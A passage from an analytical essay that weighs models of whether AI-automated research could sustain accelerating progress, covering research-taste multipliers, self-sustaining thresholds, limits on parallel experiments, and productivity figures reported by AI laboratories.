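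Jaffe and Sherburn also had to assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. Their only related evidence comes from the tasks with hidden scores, where a newer and an older model lost similar proportions of their multipliers. This suggests the trend may hold without a clear score, but the comparison covers only two models and four tasks, and the models were still given the problems.

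In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI helps research only by getting more out of each unit of compute spent on running AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second route, in which better taste gets more out of each unit of experiment compute. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experiments 0.151 more productive per ECI point (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.6), which on its own is just short of the threshold of 0.154. The other part of the budget pays for AI researchers, whose work improves by γ per point. If AI directs everything, and a share *e* of spending goes to experiments, progress sustains itself when

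0.151 × e + γ × (1 − e) > 0.154

γ has to exceed 0.157 if half the money goes to experiments, and 0.21 is enough even if 95% does. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so most of their range is high enough in both cases. But they derived that range from a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute for compute at the time of use, and they describe it as out of date.

The result also depends on the laboratory employing no human researchers. Suppose people still take a third of the budget, experiments take 60%, and AI researchers take the remaining 7%. Even if AI directs all the experiments and γ is 0.3, the sum is about 0.11, well below the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn find that with a third of spending on people, the loop never sustains itself once experiments take more than about 30%. OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 went mostly to experiments, so a laboratory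 with a similar spending pattern would not reach the threshold.

There is also a risk of counting the same benefit twice. If an AI researcher's work improves partly because the AI chooses better experiments, γ already includes some of the taste effect. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that it includes none. Both routes add to the total, so any overlap would raise the γ needed for a self-sustaining loop.

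### Running many experiments at once

The models so far have assumed that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion. The AI Futures Model includes a penalty for working in parallel, counting a tenfold increase in experiment compute as only a 4.5-fold increase and a tenfold increase in coding labour as a 3.2-fold increase. But it applies the same penalty to every further tenfold increase, so more effort can still speed up progress without limit.

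Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI and a co-author of the Cunningham paper, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. He gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, and some of these depend on earlier ones. In his model, research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers and compute available or the technology for dividing up and recombining their work, which includes better simulators and ways of coordinating teams of agents.

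What happens after automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual forecasts hold.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the algorithms themselves, an explosion still occurs but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

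Trammell does not claim to know which case applies, and says that hardly anyone has studied the question.

Progress on training recipes is limited partly by how long a training run takes. The steps of a run have to happen in sequence, so adding processors can shorten it only so far. If a full-size trial takes three months, a company can fit in only four rounds a year that each build on the last, even with unlimited hardware. Better taste is especially valuable in that situation because it raises the gain from each round. But choosing a whole batch of experiments at once is harder, and TasteVal doesn't test it.

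In the autoresearch experiment, 16 GPUs reached a given score eight times as fast as a single GPU, while the AI Futures penalty would predict about six times. The penalty looks a little pessimistic at that scale, if anything, but Trammell's ceiling would appear only with far more agents. He suggests testing for the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time, and seeing when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

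AI researchers already often repeat each other's work. The four copies of Opus 5.5 in the Athanor project picked the same training data within an hour. Trammell similarly argues that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones. He also treats taste as a separate source of acceleration that remains even if parallel work is limited.

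### What the laboratories report

The companies have the data that would test these models, but most of what they publish measures the work going into research, not the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect several such figures. Besides the fourfold productivity gain that its staff reported, Anthropic says each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI's estimate of the share of research tasks that agents finish is closer to real work, but it also measures tasks completed rather than the pace of progress.

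The CES function gives a sense of what such gains would do to the pace of research. If compute is fixed and AI really does multiply cognitive labour by the reported amount, then:

| Reported gain | Pace of progress if ρ = −0.4 | Pace of progress if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (METR survey, low) | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2x (METR survey, high) | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 8x (code merged per engineer) | 2.3x | 2.8x |

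Even taken at face value, Anthropic's fourfold figure implies at most a doubling of the pace of research. The last row is the least reliable, because an engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't done eight times as much research. Ramez Naam's complaint that automatic tests favour clear-cut tasks also applies to code counts, since agents take over the easily specified work first. None of the rows includes better taste, which would multiply the pace directly.

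OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, but the company hasn't published it for either date. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. It also means research inputs are growing faster than the tripling in their calculation. Unless algorithms have been improving faster to match, the return to research is below the 1 they assumed, and AI would need to add more than 15% per point to sustain its own progress.
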